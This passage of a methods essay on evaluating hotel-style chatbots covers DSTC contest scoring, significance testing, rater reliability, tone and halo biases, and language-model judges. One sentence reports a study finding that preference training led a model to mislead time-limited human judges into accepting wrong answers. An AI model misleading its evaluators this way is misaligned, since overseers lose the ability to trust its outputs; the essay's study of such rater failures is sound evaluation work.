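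| 11 | 13 | 8 | 0.9819 | 4.385 |
| 12 | 20 | 11 | 0.9711 | 4.365 |

Team 18, the group from RWTH Aachen, moves from seventh place to first. Team 19, the winner, drops to fifth, and Team 3 drops from second to ninth. The gap between the first and last finalists also shrinks, from 0.26 points in the official scores to 0.11. Over half of the official spread came from recognising the question, which the crowd workers did not rate.

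The new order isn't necessarily correct, because each team's mean covers a different set of turns. Of the 1,981 turns that needed a document, Team 19 detected about 1,945 and Team 18 about 1,848. Team 19's extra turns may have been harder, for example because the traveller's question was vague. If Team 19 detected every turn that Team 18 did and its answers on the other 97 averaged 3.9, the two teams had the same mean on the turns they shared.

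Whether a score should include detection depends on its purpose. A traveller who asks about parking and gets another question about the booking has received a bad answer, so a score for the whole system should count missed turns. But the DSTC9 formula penalises a missed turn more than a rater could, because the turn adds nothing to the sum, as if it had scored 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If each missed turn had counted as a 1 and false alarms had not been penalised, Team 19 would still have beaten Team 18 by 4.38 to 4.24. The official winner therefore has a good claim to being the best whole system, but the ratings don't show that it wrote the best answers. It would be cleaner to have workers rate what each system said on every turn, including missed ones, and to publish the detection score separately.

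In DSTC11, the organisers again weighted the human scores in this way. Nearly every finalist detected over 99.6 percent of the turns, so the weighting changed scores by less than 0.02 points. The gaps were so small that this still affected which teams scored above the human reference responses. Officially, only Team 6 had a higher average, but Teams 6, 8 and 2 all do when the weighting is divided out.

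The DSTC10 report doesn't say whether the organisers weighted the human scores, but they used the same evaluation criteria as in DSTC9, which suggests that they did. Weighting would make a big difference, because detection was much harder in spoken conversations. The GPT-2 baseline had an F-measure of only 0.7954. If its accuracy score of 2.74 is weighted, its answers on the detected turns averaged 3.45, and its gap to the human reference responses shrinks from 0.83 to 0.13.

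The same calculation gives the winner, B10, an accuracy of 3.79, above the 3.58 of the human reference responses. That would be strange, since B10 picked the wrong document for about 14 percent of the turns it detected. Either the workers had trouble recognising wrong answers or the organisers left the human scores unweighted, but the report doesn't make clear which.

### Two tests of the same two teams

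Kim and colleagues found that Team 19's lead in DSTC9 was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for appropriateness and for the average, but not for accuracy. They then had three workers compare the answers of Teams 19 and 3 side by side and choose the more appropriate or the more accurate one, with the majority deciding. This time the two teams were about equal on appropriateness, and Team 19 was more accurate.

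The two results look contradictory, possibly because they compared different teams. The report doesn't name the opponent in the first test. If it was the next-best team on each rating, the opponent was Team 3 for appropriateness but Team 15 for accuracy, only 0.012 points behind the winner. In that case, the first test didn't compare the accuracy of Team 19 with that of Team 3, which was 0.044 points behind.

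If Team 3 was the opponent throughout, other explanations are possible. Accuracy scores can vary more than appropriateness scores, since one wrong snippet can turn a 5 into a 1, and that variation makes a lead harder to confirm. A side-by-side comparison also makes a factual difference obvious. A worker who sees "$25 a day" next to "$14 a day" has to check the document, while one who sees only the false price might let it pass.

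The disagreement about appropriateness remains under either reading. Team 19 led by only 0.029 points in the ratings, and detection can't have caused that lead, because Team 3 was slightly better at detection. A lead this small can be real and still disappear when workers choose between two natural-sounding answers. Team 19 was probably more accurate than Team 3, and any difference in appropriateness was probably too small to matter.

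### Comparing answers to the same question

The DSTC organisers used a paired test, which is the right kind when several chatbots answer the same questions. Some questions are harder than others for every chatbot, and a paired test removes this variation by using only the difference between two chatbots' scores on each question.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
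| Chatbot A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts a result. For a paired test, it is the standard deviation of the differences (0.53) divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.19. The lead of 0.5 is 2.6 times the standard error, and the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.03. An unpaired test, which treats the two rows as answers to unrelated questions, has a standard error of 0.57 and a p-value of 0.39.

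With so few questions, however, even the paired t-test gives too small a p-value. It assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, but these are all 0 or 1. A permutation test avoids this assumption by calculating how often a lead this large would appear if chance alone decided which chatbot did better. The chatbots differed on only four questions, and A won all four. By chance, one chatbot or the other would win all four in 2 of 16 cases, so the p-value is 0.125. With several hundred questions, the two tests usually give almost the same answer.

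Ranking many systems also increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Twelve finalists form 66 pairs, so if all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at a 5 percent threshold would produce about three "significant" differences. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. A researcher who cares only about whether a new chatbot beats the current one can avoid the problem by naming that comparison in advance.

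### Allowing for other questions and other raters

A t-test on mean scores deals with luck in the choice of questions, but the choice of raters also involves luck. If the study happened to recruit several people who dislike chatty answers, a chatty chatbot will do badly on every question. An interval can allow for both if the researcher resamples the data, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the study, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the chatbots' answers to a question together.
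2. Draw raters in the same way, and keep the ratings that the chosen raters gave to the chosen questions.
3. Calculate the difference between the two chatbots from this new set of ratings.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

The calculation in step 3 can be as complicated as the researcher likes. For DSTC9 it would be the whole formula, including precision and recall, which an ordinary t-test can't handle. The researcher can also record each system's rank in every repeat, and should tell readers if it varies widely, such as from second to ninth. Questions that come from the same conversation or rely on the same hotel entry should stay together in step 1, because a fault in the entry affects them all. Drawing questions and raters at the same time tends to make the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than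 making it too narrow.

Treating every rating as independent is a common error that makes confidence intervals too narrow. If three people rate each of 200 pairs of answers, the study has 600 rated differences but only 200 questions. Suppose the real difference between two chatbots varies from question to question with a variance of 0.3, and the raters' errors add a variance of 0.9 to each rated difference. The correct standard error is the square root of (0.3 + 0.9/3)/200, or 0.055. Treating all 600 differences as independent gives the square root of 1.2/600, or 0.045, which makes the interval nearly a fifth too narrow.

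A mixed model is the other main option. It describes each rating as a sum:

rating = chatbot's average + difficulty of the question + severity of the rater + quality of this particular answer + chance

The researcher wants to compare the chatbots' averages. The model treats questions, raters and answers as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. It is especially useful when some raters have scored more of one chatbot's answers than another's. In the earlier example of a harsh and a lenient rater, it recovers the full 25 points by which both raters preferred chatbot A.

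The term for the particular answer is easy to forget. Without it, the model treats three ratings of one answer as evidence from three answers, the error just described. Neither this model nor standardising can separate a rater's severity from a chatbot's quality if each rater scored only one chatbot. The model also has an ordinal version for scores from 1 to 5.

If the same raters scored two chatbots on the same questions, the resampled interval is probably enough to compare them, and it is much easier to explain than the mixed model. The mixed model is worth the trouble when raters were assigned unevenly.

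### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed to detect a difference depends on its size, d, and on the variance, V, of the two chatbots' differences from question to question. For an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number is about

7.85 × V / d²

The contests didn't publish V, but we can estimate it roughly from their significance tests if we assume that these compared the winner with the runner-up on each rating, using one mean score per turn. In DSTC9, a lead of 0.029 for appropriateness was significant over 1,981 turns, which requires the standard deviation of the differences to be below about 0.50. In DSTC10, a lead of 0.050 was not significant over 683 turns, so the standard deviation there was above about 0.51. A standard deviation of 0.5, which means a V of 0.25, is a fair guess for good conditions.

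Ordinary crowd ratings may vary more. If a single rating has a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.30, as in the earlier calculations, real quality has a variance of 0.30 and the raters' errors 0.70. If the quality of two chatbots' answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.5, the real differences also have a variance of 0.30. The errors affect both answers, and averaging over k raters divides them by k:

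V = 0.30 + 2 × 0.70 / k

With three raters per answer, V is 0.77. The table gives the approximate number of questions for both values.

| Difference to detect | V = 0.25 | V = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 150 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed. Adding raters has a limited benefit because it reduces only the second part of V. For a difference of 0.05, one rater per answer requires about 5,300 questions, or roughly 10,700 ratings across both chatbots. Three raters require about 2,400 questions and 14,400 ratings, and ten raters require about 1,400 questions and 27,600 ratings. At $15 an hour and one minute per rating, wages for the accuracy ratings alone would be about $2,700, $3,600 or $6,900, respectively. As before, one rater per answer is the cheapest option if there are enough questions to ask.

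Before paying for any of this, the researcher should decide whether 0.05 points matter. On a five-point scale, a chatbot's mean accuracy score rises by that much if one answer in 80 changes from a 1 to a 5. For a hotel that gets 1,000 questions a day, that would be about 12 fewer badly wrong answers, which may well be worth having. The mean could also rise by 0.05 because one answer in 20 improved from a 4 to a 5, which few guests would notice. Both changes have the same effect on the mean, which is another reason to publish how often each chatbot received each score.

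By this standard, DSTC9 had enough turns to separate its winner from the middle of the field, but not to rank the teams in second to ninth place. DSTC11's test set was larger, with 2,799 turns, but the winner led the runner-up by only 0.0076 points. Even with a V of 0.25, confirming a lead that small would take about 34,000 turns. The report gives no significance test for the ranking, and the organisers could fairly have declared all seven finalists tied.

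## Testing whether each rating measures what it names

A significant lead in accuracy ratings shows that workers consistently scored one chatbot's answers higher, but not why. They may have checked each answer against the document, or they may have rewarded the chatbot that sounded more confident. Extra raters and high agreement can't show which they did, because all the workers may make the same mistake.

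A researcher can test validity in three ways:

- Plant errors in some responses and see whether the accuracy scores fall.
- Have experts check the facts in a sample of real responses, and compare their findings with the crowd's scores.
- Check whether the accuracy and appropriateness ratings respond to different things.

### Planted errors

The hidden checks described earlier use blatant errors to exclude careless workers. A planted-error test evaluates the remaining workers' ratings, so the planted errors should resemble those chatbots make.

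For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, language mistakes and factual errors. One faulty answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Raters compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The 377 crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970). The 20 experts rated the short correct answers higher (1029 to 892). By the Elo formula, crowd workers would choose the long answer with errors over the short correct one about 58 percent of the time, and experts about 31 percent.

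These workers judged overall quality and had no reference document. But asking them about accuracy separately didn't significantly improve their ratings, so a separate accuracy question doesn't guarantee that workers check the facts.

Giving workers a document helps only if they read it. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short promotional lines about hotels, with each hotel's description shown on the screen. Every worker's batch of ten included two planted errors, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24 percent of the workers passed these checks, even though passing earned a bonus.

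Many of the workers also marked errors that weren't there. When experts re-examined 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the text. A planted-error test therefore needs correct responses as well as faulty ones, and the useful measure is the gap between the two groups' scores.

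### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provide the best-known evidence that tone affects accuracy ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications and answer how-to questions. Some hidden instructions told the models to respond in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others asked for simple or complex language, and some responses had no extra instruction.

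Workers on Prolific with perfect approval records judged 1,500 responses. One group answered yes or no to whether a response contained each type of error, a second group rated its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 responses themselves and used their findings as the expert standard. The table shows how often each group found an error, excluding responses where the model refused to answer.

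| Instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Misrepresents the request, crowd | Misrepresents the request, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The experts found about twice as many factual errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, while the crowd reported less than a third as many. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowd.

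For factual errors, the instructions told workers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The last two columns are closer to an accuracy rating, because the request for a summary contained the whole article and the request for a product description contained the specification. The crowd's rate fell with assertiveness here too, so tone affected workers even when they had the source in view.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The experts' percentages work out to about 6 faulty responses out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, and a difference that small could be chance. The experts had also proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they could usually have guessed the instruction from the response's tone.

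The way the study combined the crowd's answers probably also exaggerates the gap. Four workers annotated each response, and the majority decided whether it had an error, with ties counting as half an error. If workers notice errors in different responses, a majority vote discards most of the errors they find. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But workers who each flagged a random 16 percent of responses would also reach 0.64, and their majority vote would flag about 7 percent, close to the 6 percent in that experiment.

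Under the same extreme assumption, the crowd's 7.1 and 2.2 percent would correspond to individual workers flagging about 16 and 9 percent. Tone would have a smaller effect, but still in the opposite direction to the experts' findings.

### Later tests with the source in view

Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed both what the models said and how they said it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone while keeping the content fixed. A model explained its moral judgement of an illustrated scenario, and the researchers planted an error in most of the explanations. They set the tone separately by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers saw one scenario, its picture and one explanation, and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

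| Explanation | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Leaves out a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% |

Workers reported errors in 50.4 percent of hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. The paper describes these figures as averages over the three kinds of error, but the average over those kinds is 58 percent, so the figures must also include sound explanations. Some of the drop from hedged to confident explanations may therefore come from fewer false alarms on sound ones. Tone made the most difference for omissions, which were also the hardest errors to find.

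This supports the 2023 result, though the effect is much smaller. The scenario and picture served as the reference document, but whether a moral argument lacks a step is more debatable than the price of parking. It would be easy to run the same experiment with hotel entries.

Other studies also suggest that people with the source in front of them accept faulty text, whatever its tone. For *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues used five language models to check four collections of summaries. In one collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 40 percent of the summaries that people had called faithful. In the other three, the share was 2 to 14 percent. An annotator confirmed most of the flagged problems in the small check described earlier.

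The problem may grow as developers train models to please raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had time-limited judges check a model's answers on a reading task. False positives, where judges accepted a wrong answer as correct, rose by 24.1 percent after the model was trained on human preferences.

### Running an expert check

For a hotel chatbot, an expert can be anyone who knows the hotel's entries and has time to compare every statement with them. How the experts check matters more than their job title. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two annotators who had passed a quiz on difficult cases judged each sentence of a summary. Anyone who called a sentence unfaithful had to quote evidence from the source and explain the reasoning. Software highlighted the relevant passages because finding them took the most time.

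Experts can be swayed by tone too. A researcher can reduce this risk by giving them bare statements ("breakfast starts at 6") instead of the chatbot's wording. The researcher should also hide the crowd's scores from them.

The comparison should be made response by response, because two groups can each report errors in 10 percent of responses without flagging any of the same ones. Hosking and colleagues' table of overall rates wouldn't show this. A more useful figure is the share of faulty responses that the crowd gave a 4 or 5 for accuracy. Estimating it requires a fair number of faulty responses. If the experts find 20 and the crowd gave high scores to 12 of them, the crowd missed 60 percent, but the true rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. With a good chatbot, a random sample of 100 responses may not contain even 20 faulty ones, which is another reason to plant some.

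### When one impression decides several scores

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* gives the clearest recent sign of a halo effect. Müller and colleagues averaged the crowd workers' scores for each film conversation, calculated how strongly each pair of the 18 qualities correlated, and grouped those that rose and fell together:

- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency
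- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness.

These three groups were also closely related to one another. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy (how well the system lets users express and refine their preferences) were each distinct. The researchers conclude that most of the 18 scores reflect a single impression of quality.

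They may be right, but correlations alone can't prove it. Someone who recommends suitable films is more useful, so accuracy and usefulness should correlate even if raters judge each one perfectly. The workers also had no reference document, so they had little except their general impression to judge accuracy by.

The qualities that seemed distinct may also be less so, because random errors weaken correlations. If the errors in two scores are independent, their correlation can't be much higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For accuracy (reliability 0.69) and humanness (0.41), this limit is 0.53. Humanness may therefore seem distinct partly because workers couldn't rate it consistently.

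Researchers can test for a halo within individual raters by splitting each conversation's workers into two halves. They correlate one half's accuracy scores with the other half's usefulness scores across conversations, then compare the result with the correlation when both scores come from the same half. The two correlations should be similar if the qualities truly go together. A much higher correlation within the same workers means that their personal impressions are linking the scores. Müller and colleagues published their ratings, so anyone can run this test.

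Two further results from Hosking and colleagues suggest a halo effect. In the first, workers rated some responses that a model had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but no less true than the model's other responses. Workers reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. For example, a correct statement about a hotel's pool might lose accuracy points if the traveller had asked about breakfast.

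In the second, one group of workers checked responses for errors and then rated their overall quality, while another group rated only quality. Nearly every type of error correlated more strongly with the quality scores from the group that had checked for errors. This gives some support to using separate raters for accuracy and appropriateness, although checking for errors could also have made workers care more about them.

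### The two ratings in the DSTC contests

The contests collected accuracy and appropriateness ratings in separate tasks, which should limit the halo effect within each worker's ratings. But a confident tone can sway both the worker rating accuracy and the worker rating appropriateness, so separate tasks don't rule out a shared bias.

A rough check is whether the two ratings put the finalists in the same order. Spearman's correlation can be calculated from the published scores. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, it is

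1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In DSTC10, the squared differences for the eight finalists add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. The table gives the results for all three contests, using the scores Kim and colleagues published. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals.

| Contest | Finalists | Correlation | Range | With detection divided out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC9 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.87 | 0.48 |
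| DSTC10 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.98 | 0.74 |
| DSTC11 | 7 | −0.25 | −0.84 to 0.62 | −0.11 |

The ranges are far too wide to conclude that workers separated the two qualities in DSTC11 and confused them in DSTC10. A single team can greatly change a correlation. Leaving out Team 13, which came third for accuracy and eleventh for appropriateness, raises the DSTC9 correlation from 0.59 to 0.85. In DSTC11, leaving out the most accurate team raises the correlation from −0.25 to 0.20.

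Both official scores also include the detection score, which pushes them in the same direction. The last column removes this effect, and the correlation falls in both DSTC9 and DSTC10. The DSTC10 figure assumes that the organisers weighted the scores there too.

The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Weak systems tend to be bad at everything, so including them raises it. Adding just the GPT-2 baseline to the twelve DSTC9 finalists raises the correlation from 0.59 to 0.68. When all systems score nearly the same on a scale, as with the encyclopedia's faithfulness scores that Hussain and Nielbo collected, we can't learn much about how that scale relates to another.

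### What automatic measures add

If the two ratings measure different qualities, they should also follow different automatic measures. Accuracy should depend on the reference document more than appropriateness does. *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* reports these correlations for finalists with published responses:

| Automatic measure | DSTC9 accuracy | DSTC9 appropriateness | DSTC10 accuracy | DSTC10 appropriateness |
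|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising questions that need a document | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Picking the right document | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap with the document (F1) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Question-and-answer check against the document (Q²) | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Word overlap with the human response (BLEU-1) | 0.64 | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.29 |

Q² turns parts of a response into questions and checks whether the document gives the same answers, so it depends less on shared wording than word overlap does. In both contests, Q² scores matched the accuracy ratings more closely than the appropriateness ratings, as they should if the ratings are valid. Word overlap scores showed this pattern only in DSTC9.

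Across all twelve DSTC9 finalists, the published scores for picking the right document have a correlation of 0.59 with accuracy and 0.92 with appropriateness. This is surprising, since a wrong document should damage accuracy most, but Team 13 is again responsible for much of the gap. Without Team 13, the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.89.

For DSTC11, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy ratings and success at finding the relevant reviews, but only −0.14 for appropriateness. This is the most surprising result, because the accuracy scores were so close together that they seemed almost meaningless. Once the detection weighting is divided out, the accuracy ratings rank the seven finalists in exactly the same order as their success at finding reviews, which random ratings would do once in 5,040 times.

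Luck must have helped somewhat, because neighbouring teams were only 0.002 to 0.006 points apart, but the result suggests that at least some workers were judging accuracy. It is also a clue to why the DSTC11 scores were so low. Many careless workers would bring the systems' means closer together without changing their order, whereas workers who scored how favourable a response was would have no reason to reproduce this order.

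### Separating a halo from real quality

The high correlation in DSTC10 may reflect a halo, or, as suggested earlier, the better systems may simply have been better at both things.

A planted-error test can separate the two explanations because the researcher decides which qualities go together. Suppose a traveller has booked a room for two nights and asks when breakfast is. The hotel's entry lists breakfast from 7 to 10 a.m. The researcher writes four replies, one for each combination of a true or false time and a suitable or unsuitable ending. The expected scores follow the definitions suggested earlier, and the halo scores are invented.

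| Reply | Expected accuracy | Expected appropriateness | Accuracy with a halo | Appropriateness with a halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Breakfast is from 7 to 10. Can I help with anything else?" | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| "Breakfast is from 6 to 9. Can I help with anything else?" | 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| "Breakfast is from 7 to 10. How many nights will you be staying?" | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| "Breakfast is from 6 to 9. How many nights will you be staying?" | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

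Factual accuracy and fit to the conversation are unrelated in this set of responses, so the expected scores for the two have a correlation of zero. With the halo effect, the correlation is 0.65, which can only come from the raters.

In the halo column, replies with a suitable ending have a mean accuracy of 3.6, and those with an unsuitable ending 2.8. The ending has nothing to do with the breakfast times, so the difference of 0.8 is the size of the halo. Comparing the appropriateness scores of replies with true and false times also gives a difference of 0.8. Workers who rate appropriateness without seeing the document can't produce this second halo unless the false time is implausible. Running the test once with separate raters and once with raters who give both scores would show how much using separate raters reduces the halo.

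If the spillover is close to zero but the scores of real chatbots still correlate strongly, some chatbots are probably better at both. If there is some spillover, the researcher can estimate how much it matters. In the halo columns, the unsuitable ending lowers appropriateness by 2 points and accuracy by 0.8, or 0.4 points of accuracy for each point of appropriateness. The DSTC10 finalists' appropriateness scores spanned 0.25 points, so even a halo this strong would explain only about 0.10 of the 0.36 points between their highest and lowest accuracy scores.

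The test can also check whether a confident tone affects accuracy scores. If the time is wrong, "Breakfast is definitely from 6 to 9" and "I think breakfast is from 6 to 9" both deserve a 1 for accuracy. With the correct time, both wordings deserve a 5. If confident wording raises all the scores equally, it favours confident chatbots, but raters can still tell true from false. If it raises the scores of false replies more than those of true ones, it makes errors harder to detect. One sign of this would be a gap between true and false replies that shrinks from 2.4 points with cautious wording to 1.8 with confident wording.

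Forty questions, each with the four basic versions of a reply, make 160 replies. Three accuracy ratings of each reply would cost about $120 in wages at the rate assumed earlier, and the appropriateness ratings would cost the same. If raters are as inconsistent as in the earlier calculations and the spillover is similar for every question, this many ratings is enough to detect a spillover of about 0.2 points. No rater should see two versions of the same reply, because comparing them would reveal the error.

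The planted replies should be mixed with ordinary ones and match them in length and style. Some should leave out a condition instead of stating something false, for example by giving the breakfast times without mentioning that breakfast isn't served on Sundays. Park and colleagues' workers missed most errors of this kind, so a test with only false prices and times would overstate the raters' accuracy.

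## Using language models as raters or as help for raters

At the rate assumed earlier, three crowd ratings for each of 2,000 replies cost about $1,500 in wages, and a developer has to pay again after every change to the chatbot. An LLM judge can score the same replies for far less. It can also do just part of the work, by scoring the easy replies or finding the relevant passage for a human rater.

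### The same two questions in separate requests

To copy the DSTC arrangement, the researcher writes two prompts. The accuracy prompt contains the instructions, the conversation, the reference document and the response. The appropriateness prompt leaves out the document. Unlike a human rater, a model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the same model can answer both questions without the document affecting its appropriateness rating.

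The judge may still have learned some facts in training, such as a famous hotel's check-in time. In their prompt for the Danish encyclopedia, Hussain and Nielbo therefore told the judge not to use prior knowledge. They had it pick out the main claims in an answer, check each against the retrieved sources and then score faithfulness from 1 to 5.

Two features of this prompt would make it less suitable for rating a hotel chatbot. It collects three scores in one request, with the sources in view, so one score can influence the others. It also gives the lowest relevance score whenever the chatbot replies that it can't find the information, which would lower the score for correctly reporting a gap in the hotel's entries.

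### Comparing a judge with people

Hussain and Nielbo compared their judge, Qwen3-32B, with the mean scores of three people on 100 answers:

| Quality | People's mean | Judge's mean | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.78 | 4.82 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Relevance | 4.18 | 4.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Although the two average errors are similar, the small error for faithfulness is weak evidence that the judge matches human raters. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have missed the human faithfulness scores by only 0.22 points on average (5 − 4.78), compared with 0.82 for relevance. The rank correlation is more informative.

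Scores from different judges cannot be compared directly. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model from the same family as the first judge, ranked the encyclopedia's five search methods in the same order for faithfulness on real users' questions, but scored each of them 0.12 to 0.16 points lower. That difference is larger than the 0.11-point gap between the best and worst methods under the first judge. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a chatbot could easily mistake the resulting shift in scores for a fall in quality.

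The check should also measure the model's agreement with people in the same way as people's agreement with each other. Amani and colleagues found that their judge, gpt-5.6-luna, came within one point of the median of three people's scores for 67 percent of responses on factuality, 77 percent on relevance and 73 percent on completeness. Individual people came within one point of each other more often (83 to 87 percent), although a median should be easier to match than one person's score. With only 30 responses, the gap is uncertain.

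When assessing whether cited sources supported a claim, the automated judge matched the human labels 93.1 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 78.2 percent of the time. The 93.1 percent must measure agreement with a combined human label, because if three people agree in 78.2 percent of pairs, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match individuals only about 89 percent of the time. The judge did well, but the two percentages don't show that it was better than a person.

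### Item response theory

Comparing scores doesn't show whether a judge would give the same scores if someone reworded the prompt slightly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests this with a method from school examinations. Item response theory assumes that each student has a hidden ability, and that each exam question has its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong students from weak ones. In the study, a chatbot's response takes the place of the student, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The model is

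probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − b)))

Here q is the response's hidden quality, b is the quality at which this prompt gives a score of k or more half the time, and a is how sharply the prompt separates good responses from bad. Suppose b is 1 when k is 3. If a is 2, a response with a quality of 2 has an 88 percent chance of scoring at least 3, and one with a quality of 0 has a 12 percent chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so the score is much weaker evidence of the response's quality.

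The researchers tested seven language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which were old by late 2026. One of the datasets was Topical-Chat, which contains conversations based on facts. Each judge scored the responses with the original prompt and with three altered copies, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judges answered yes or no on groundedness, which is whether the response uses the fact supplied for it, and rated naturalness on a three-point scale.

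The study reports two main measures of consistency. Reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses rather than uncertainty, and the researchers accept values of 0.70 or more. Prompt sensitivity is how much the prompt versions differ in how tightly they group responses of similar quality under the same score, and the researchers accept values of 0.10 or less. The table shows the range across the seven judges.

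| Measure | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, original prompt | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
| Reliability, detailed definitions | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Reliability, detailed definitions and written reasoning | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Prompt sensitivity, detailed definitions | 0.03 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Correlation with human scores, original prompt | 0.40 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.49 |

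Detailed definitions made most judges less sensitive to the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt sensitivity fell from 0.17 to 0.04 for groundedness and from 0.29 to 0.12 for naturalness. The paper describes slight gains in reliability from also asking for written reasoning, but for groundedness, the reliability of five of the seven judges fell below 0.70. A five-point scale raised the reliability of naturalness scores to between 0.91 and 0.95, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

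The published prompt has faults that make these results hard to apply. It has a place for the conversation and one for the response, but none for the fact. Unless the researchers put the fact in with the conversation, the judges had to score whether a response used a fact they weren't given. The prompt also gives the naturalness scale as 1 to 5 in one line and 1 to 3 in another, and it puts all five questions in one request.

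More fundamentally, the hidden quality in this model is whatever the judge's scores have in common. A judge that gave higher scores to long responses would do so under all four prompts and could have excellent reliability. The method can detect inconsistent scoring, but checking whether consistent scores are right requires an outside standard.

### When people agree more with the judge than with each other

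Language-model judges are usually checked against human scores, and they can match those scores surprisingly well. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents recover when a caller interrupts them. The judge chose which of two responses better advanced the call and, in a separate task, decided whether a response met every requirement on a short list, such as not repeating what the caller had already heard.

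Workers on Prolific answered the same questions about 300 items per task, drawn from five voice agents. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pairing.

| Who is compared | Advancing the call | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge (GPT-5.4-mini) and a person | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Second judge (Gemini 3 Flash) and a person | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two people | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| The two judges | 0.75 | 0.70 |

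Salimi and colleagues explain the judge's higher agreement with people by the fact that it is a single fixed rater. Each task had about 30 annotators, who rated about 20 items each, so a comparison of two people includes the habits and slips of both, while a comparison with the judge includes those of only one person. The explanation is sound, though the judge's advantage on recovery is tiny. In plain percentages, the main judge agreed with people on recovery slightly less often than people agreed with each other (71 against 73 percent).

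The human check also depended partly on a language model. Because the conversations were long, a model summarised the relevant parts and reworded the question for the annotators. The main judge gave much the same verdicts when it was given only the summary, so the difference between the judge's material and the annotators' doesn't explain the results. But the annotators had little chance of noticing if the summary left out something important.

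### The cap on a judge's correlation with people

Suppose a judge measured quality perfectly. Its scores would still not correlate perfectly with human scores, because these contain errors. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the people's, then

correlation with human scores = correlation with real quality × √(reliability of the human scores)

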